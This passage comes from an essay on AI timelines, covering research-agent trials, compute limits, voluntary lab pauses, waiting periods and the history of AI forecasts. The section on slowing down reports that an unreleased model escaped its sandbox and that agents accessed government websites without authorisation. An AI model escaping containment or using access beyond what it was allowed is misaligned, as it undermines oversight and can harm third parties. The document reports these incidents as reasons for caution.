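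This design avoids two problems with other tests. The answers weren't online for the agents to find, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much noisier. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering without help, but their papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, close to those of the original researchers, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

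The oddest failure was that the agents couldn't do much to fix their drafts, even with an accurate list of faults. They had to send the drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, and say they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it. A commenter on that essay pointed out that keeping track of time and money may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. However, when Kirgis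 and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, they saw nearly all of the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the team plans further tests.

These results came out in August, three months before METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings can be true if people still choose the questions and notice the dead ends, while AI removes the delay in testing ideas. In that case, AI can speed up research a lot without being able to do it alone, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is further away than the acceleration suggests.

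Companies may not need open-ended research. They might make a lot of progress by having agents improve scores that a computer can check. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to make systems faster and cheaper but doubt that it will lead to explosive progress, and they concede that open-ended skill may not be necessary. Much of the disagreement about 2027 is over whether it is, and two rejected papers and a rising benchmark index can't settle that question.

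### Running out of chips, money and attention

Even an AI with every necessary ability would need chips to run on and experiments to learn from. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its GPT-6 Astra model was straining its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company in that position has to divide its chips between research and serving the customers who pay for it.

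The effect of a shortage on Cotra's forecast is easy to estimate. Effective compute has reached about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the middle of her estimate for transformative AI, which was about 10<sup>35</sup>. The table starts from December 2026, with chips continuing to get cheaper at the rate Cotra expected, about 1.3-fold a year.

| What happens | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date of reaching 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP |
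|---|---:|---|
| Growth continues as measured | 10.7 times | Late 2031 |
| Budgets stop growing | 4.0 times | Spring 2035 |
| Budgets stop growing, and algorithms improve only twofold a year instead of threefold | 2.6 times | Late 2038 |

The last row may be more realistic than the second, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. By this method, a severe shortage would therefore delay strong AI by roughly three to seven years. That would be a large change to a forecast of 2027, but it isn't long enough to justify a forecast of 2080.

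A fall in AI shares could lengthen timelines even if nothing went wrong in the labs, because budgets that have to multiply every year depend on investors staying enthusiastic. Funding hasn't run out yet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares made a record-breaking debut on the Nasdaq in November, although they fell below the offer price of $83 within the month.

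Some shortages are hard to see in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan note that few people thought about energy infrastructure for data centres until companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in them. They invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a job. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

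They warn that even a hundredfold speed-up of some parts could leave overall progress only slightly faster. That's true if the remaining parts are large. With *p* at 50%, a hundredfold speed-up makes the whole job only about twice as fast, but with *p* at 90% it becomes about 9 times faster, and with *p* at 99%, about 50 times. So either side can use the law to support its case, and the answer depends on how much of AI research remains hard to automate.

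Human review is one of the parts that are hard to speed up. Suppose a programming task takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 5 hours to 1.4, a 3.6-fold speed-up. But the review may take longer, because AI tends to write more code and nobody on the team wrote it themselves. If the review takes three hours, the speed-up is only 1.5-fold, and if it takes 4.6 hours, there is no speed-up. The programmer may well still feel much faster, because someone else does the extra reviewing.

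Something like this may be happening at the AI companies. Engineers at Anthropic ship eight times as much code as they used to, but METR estimates that the company's overall progress is only twice as fast. Review isn't the only reason for the gap, since experiments take time and some of the extra code isn't worth much.

The best reply is that AI can review work too. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean has already removed the problem. For ordinary code, companies have to trust the AI that does the checking, and the incidents of 2026 gave them reasons to be careful.

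### Choosing to slow down

Those incidents have led to delays. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios reported that the pause was two weeks long and covered some of the company's reinforcement learning.

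The second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but didn't meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the training pause from 20 September to 1 October.

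The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, they would have delayed its milestones by that long, but the real delay was probably shorter because other research continued.

A new condition for training may be the more lasting change. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that became a rule, no such run could continue until somebody showed it was safe enough.

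In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind over the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

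Amodei is more specific in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes that after a company trains a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

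Some critics scorned the shorter wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver ought to stop rather than slow down a little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already asked why the public should trust the industry to regulate itself when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. They're right that commercial pressure limits what a company will do alone. But both companies accepted some delay in 2026 without any law requiring it, so a forecast that assumes full speed throughout is already slightly out of date.

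### How many days does a wait buy?

Häggström calculates the delay by assuming that AI escapes human control after six more generations of models. With a 14-day wait per generation, the delay is 84 days. Waits of 60 days would make it 360 days, and waits of 90 days would make it 540, or about a year and a half.

This is too generous, because research doesn't stop during a wait. The company carries on with its previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, then a wait of *w* days costs:

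days lost per model = *w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *r*)

If *r* is 1.5, the company spends a 60-day wait doing research that would take 40 days at the faster speed, so it loses only 20 days. The table gives the total for six generations.

| Wait | If research stopped completely | New model 1.25 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days | 28 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days | 120 days | 180 days |
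| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days | 180 days | 270 days |

A proper simulation gives similar figures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waits to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, for the same reason as in the table. With the 60-day wait, someone who had expected superintelligence at the end of 2028 would expect it in early May 2029. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

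A wait slows progress more if the feedback loop becomes very fast. If models could otherwise build their successors in a month, a 60-day wait would limit them to about six generations a year. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, which seems apt because the wait is mainly meant to prevent a runaway.

The details of the rule also matter. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests that the wait should block the use of a new model but not further training. Otherwise companies would save up better algorithms during the wait and apply them all at once when it ended. She also mentions a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, which would let only AIs trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research. That would cause a much longer delay, because models nine months apart differ far more than two successive releases.

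All of these figures assume that every leading company follows the rule. If only one does, it delays the first strong AI by the length of its pause or by its lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. A company that is three months ahead and stops for a year delays the first arrival by three months. The same goes for countries. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so an American slowdown can delay strong AI by about seven months before China takes the lead, unless Chinese progress depends on copying American models or China slows down too. Amodei's delay of a year or two would therefore probably need an agreement with China, which is the third and hardest step of his September plan.

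In July, researchers at the AI Futures Project went much further, calling for superintelligence to be delayed to 2040, with more openness from the labs and power spread across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. None of the chip shortages in the table above would cause as long a delay. Governments would have to keep the same policy for more than a decade, while improvements in chips and algorithms made it steadily cheaper to break.

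## How forecasts have fared since 1950

People have been predicting thinking machines for about as long as there have been computers. Most of the early predictions that gave a date were far too early, and many people ignore today's dates for that reason. In the 2020s, though, forecasters have more often made the opposite mistake, expecting AI's test scores to rise much more slowly than they did.

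### Turing's fifty years

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do so well in his imitation game, now called the Turing test, that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. He thought a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would be enough. That is about 125 megabytes, which many home computers had by 2000.

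In 2025, Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran Turing's imitation game with nearly 500 people. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, or fifteen in a replication, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Some models were told to play a particular human character.

| System | Interrogators took it for the human | Interrogators were right |
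|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no character | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if people picked it as the human at least as often as they picked the real person, so only the first two rows pass. Turing's prediction was easier to meet. GPT-4.5 and Llama both fell below his 70% limit even without a character to play, and ELIZA missed it by only seven points.

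Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late, which is quite good for a fifty-year forecast. He was much further off about storage. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he thought would be enough.

But passing the test turned out to be weak evidence of strong AI. Bergen notes that the models won by making mistakes like a human, not by showing how much they knew, and he thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Turing also expected that by 2000 people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted, but in 2026 people still disagree about whether machines think.

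### "Any work a man can do"

The most famous failed forecast comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote that "within twenty years" machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People usually quote it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people would have a comparative advantage in something even if machines were better at everything, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Simon wrote that machines would be capable of any work "technologically", and then asked separately what would make sense economically. His guess about where people would keep their advantage was much better than his date. He named work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face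 services, where robots are still well behind people in 2026.

Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty.

In 1959, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962, he guessed 1978 for a machine that could redesign itself and set off an explosion in science. In 1965, he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970, his date for that machine was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved from about 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, though he wasn't describing quite the same machine each time. Good deserves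 some credit for giving ranges, but even the latest dates in them were too early.

At least one well-known failed forecast may have been invented. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article made errors elsewhere, calling Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could roam the Moon for months. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) still lists the quotation as a failed forecast by Minsky. He did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

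Ordinary computer scientists were more cautious than these pioneers. In 1972, Donald Michie surveyed 67 of them in Britain and America. About 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The median was around fifty years, longer than in almost all the surveys up to 2015, as Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism*. Well over half of the respondents expected human-level systems by 2022 and were too early, but the other 42% could still be right.

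AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, probably because those who expect AI soon are more likely to speak up. The impression that early researchers all expected AI within twenty years comes mostly from public predictions.

### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI might arrive soon. The next well-known forecasts came from people who extrapolated the growth of computing power.

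Hans Moravec first predicted human-level AI for 2010. That year passed without it, but he had already moved his date to 2040. Muehlhauser notes that in 2009 Moravec estimated that a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 in another 20 to 30 years. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his wider range has a few years left.

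Ray Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passed on Turing's own terms in 2025, but none has yet passed on the terms of Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which require hours of questioning. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed the prediction as "on track".

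These forecasts did better than those of the 1960s, but there are only a few and they aren't independent. Muehlhauser describes the futurists of the 1990s as a tight-knit group, and they were mostly extending the same curve.

### Is strong AI always twenty years away?

The best-known study of old forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It covers 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges.

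Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data gave this little support. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 (39%) labelled as non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, and that both groups' predictions resembled 15 that had already failed.

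The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, only one for how people had reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was a possible entry. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that the error came from a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. He added that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

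Armstrong then redid the analysis with people sorted by what they actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still sees a clear lean towards 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But the lean is weak among ordinary AI researchers, nearly as many of whom expected to wait more than 75 years. The joke is a much better fit for people who had chosen to work on AGI, presumably in part because they thought it was close.

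Resembling failed predictions is also weaker evidence against a forecast than it seems. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away, so any set of failed predictions will lean towards short timelines.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six public predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the overall median. If early forecasters had been like later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6%. Predictions from before and after 2000 looked similar.

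Muehlhauser suggests that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems reckless and anything later seems overconfident. Their forecast date would then slip by about a year every year, and in 2016 he thought the median forecast had done roughly that. But between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys moved fourteen years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, which is hard to explain if people were just giving a number that felt safe.

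Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they can't. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they said probably wasn't close, given the problem's age. Alpöge's proof, found with Claude, came fourteen years later, in November 2026.

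### Test scores rose faster than expected

In October 2026, Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members about AI's test scores, but he still predicted much slower progress than occurred. The table combines his results with two from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which scores forecasts from a 2022 tournament.

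| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |
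| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (superforecasters, 2022) | 2.3% chance | Won in July 2025 |
| The same (experts, 2022) | 8.6% chance | Won in July 2025 |

Todd had given a Millennium-type solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

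An event with a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong. But the superforecasters also gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the outcomes of the tournament's three other questions about AI test scores. Fast progress in language models caused all four results, so it's fairer to count them as one big surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

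In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. That fits a 2012 review cited by Muehlhauser, which found that extending trends usually predicts technology better than expert judgement. Extending trends is good advice, but forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. For FrontierMath, one common approach is to extend the odds of solving a problem, because percentages have to flatten out near 100. The record was 2% when one group of forecasters started predicting the 2025 scores and 40.7% by the end of that year, which is about a 34-fold rise in the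 odds. Nine more months at that rate would give about 91%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to 24% soon after the forecasting began. Starting from there, the odds only doubled over the year, and nine more months at that rate would give 55%.

Todd says he made a similar choice in early 2025, when it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the past year would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued.

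Even people who expect fast progress have struggled to predict its pace. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest 50% time horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, and that she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's latest usable figure is 17.4 hours, from April, so nobody can properly score her forecast yet, but her alarm in March seems reasonable.

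### Some forecasters got it about right

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a better record for the 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. They were also very close on a set of AI research tasks, somewhat too high on fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 81% actual), and too low on using a computer (60% against 73%) and on cybersecurity puzzles (62% against 82%).

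The forecasters mostly came from the AI Digest's newsletter and social media followers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. That half did slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. The results therefore don't suggest that people with short timelines understand AI better.

Some people have long timelines because they expect test scores to rise slowly, and the record shows that expectation to be wrong. Others expect scores to rise quickly but don't think high scores bring strong AI much closer, so a year of rising scores gives them no reason to change their minds.

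### Jobs and output

Forecasts about the economy have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament, where people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated some other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones.

Forecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve but correctly predicted that this would make little difference to the economy at first. They deserve little credit for the economic prediction, because a rule that predicted no change at all did at least as well as the typical forecaster in the 2022 tournament.

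Revenue is the big exception, having grown faster than forecast. The AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had $100 billion by July. That is very large for such young companies but only about a thousandth of the world economy, so it can grow very fast for a while before it noticeably affects any country's GDP.

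### What company leaders said

The heads of AI companies have made bolder predictions than almost anyone else. AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as missed. Three of those came from company leaders:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
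- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025.

Musk's forecasts have varied. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that in May 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, and that in November 2023 he predicted AI would surpass the smartest human within three years. Those three years have just ended. AI is now better than the best mathematicians at finding some proofs, but it still can't do many things that an ordinary office worker can.

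Amodei's miss is less clear-cut. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, so he was roughly right about his own company in 2026, though wrong about the world in 2025. Todd thinks company leaders were generally too optimistic, but only a little, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

The fourth miss is a 2016 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones. The ledger counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but his forecast was about how well software reads scans, which employment figures don't measure.

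Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years (Hunt 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five. By AGI he means a machine with every mental ability that people have, so he is predicting something close to strong AI by October 2029. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company too, has predicted human-level AI in about a decade.

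Under Todd's rule, Hassabis's two to three years could stretch by up to three times, giving a range of two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. But the rule comes from short-term forecasts, mostly about products and abilities that the companies were already working on. A company leader can foresee next year's model, but it's much less clear that he can foresee what AGI will still need after that.

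### Choosing which forecasts to score

How accurate AI forecasts look depends heavily on who scores them. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts for the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged them "just right" overall, even though the press was calling ChatGPT shocking.

| Scorer | What they scored | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | Five loud predictions | One came true |
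| Asterisk | 32 tasks from the 2016 survey | About right overall |
| Todd | Mostly AI's abilities in 2025 and 2026 | Almost everyone too slow |
| Epoch AI | The AI Digest survey for 2025 | About right on most tests, too low on revenue |

All four verdicts could be correct. The predictions that get the most attention tend to be extreme, so a list of them will contain many failures. Todd scored a period in which progress sped up, so most forecasts looked too conservative. If progress had slowed instead, the same forecasts might have looked too optimistic.

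Scores for the same forecast can differ widely depending on what is measured. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. Naam compared the scenario's time horizons with those that OpenAI and Google measure on their own research work, and found the scenario's more than 100 times too long. At 4.3 months per doubling, a factor of 100 is more than two years of progress, which is longer than the 20 months since *AI 2027* came out.

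The fairest way to judge forecasts is to fix the questions in advance and score every answer, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. Even then, the first results come from questions that settle quickly. Only 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament have been settled so far, and none of those 38 is about when AGI will arrive.

Forecasts of strong AI itself are even harder to judge because, until it arrives, they can be shown to be too early but not too late. Every predicted date that has already passed was too early. If someone in 1970 predicted strong AI for 2100 and it arrives in 2028, their error will be bigger than any of Good's, but nobody can count it yet. The failure of every expired forecast is therefore much less informative than it seems, because they would all have failed even if strong AI were arriving next week.

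### Do surprises on tests bring the date closer?

Results from 2025 and 2026 give some reason to think that forecasters who underestimated progress on test scores are also predicting strong AI too late. Anyone who expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem in 2054, and based their date for strong AI on similar reasoning, should now expect strong AI sooner.

But a milestone can also arrive early because it was a worse sign of general intelligence than people thought. Many of the first AI researchers believed that a program which played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Chess programs then became much better than people at the game but still couldn't do anything else. Researchers may have made a similar mistake about mathematics. Those surveyed in 2023 forecast HLMI for 2047, and those surveyed a year later forecast a solution to a Millennium-type problem around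 2054. They seem to have expected machines to do every human job before solving a famous problem in mathematics, but machines solved such a problem first.

How much a solved Millennium-type problem should change your forecast depends heavily on how likely you thought AI was to solve one even if strong AI wasn't close. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in 2024 you gave strong AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. You gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem by 2026 if strong AI was that close, and a 2% chance if it wasn't. If AI then solved one, your 30% should rise to about 68%. But if you now realise that the 2% should have been 6%, because a computer can check the answers to such problems and this makes them unusually well suited to AI, your 30% should rise only to about 42%. Changing a number after seeing the result is suspiciously convenient, but someone who had learned the lesson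 of chess would also change it.

Today's AI is much more general than a chess program, so the comparison shouldn't reassure anyone too much. The same models that prove theorems also write software and hold conversations. Progress over the last two years should probably move a reader's forecast for human-level AI earlier, but by less than the jump in test scores suggests.

It is also too early to tell from the record whose dates to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. A better test comes in 2030, when the institute will settle a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the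 superforecasters did. If he doesn't, there will be hardly any evidence that the superforecasters understood AI better, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.
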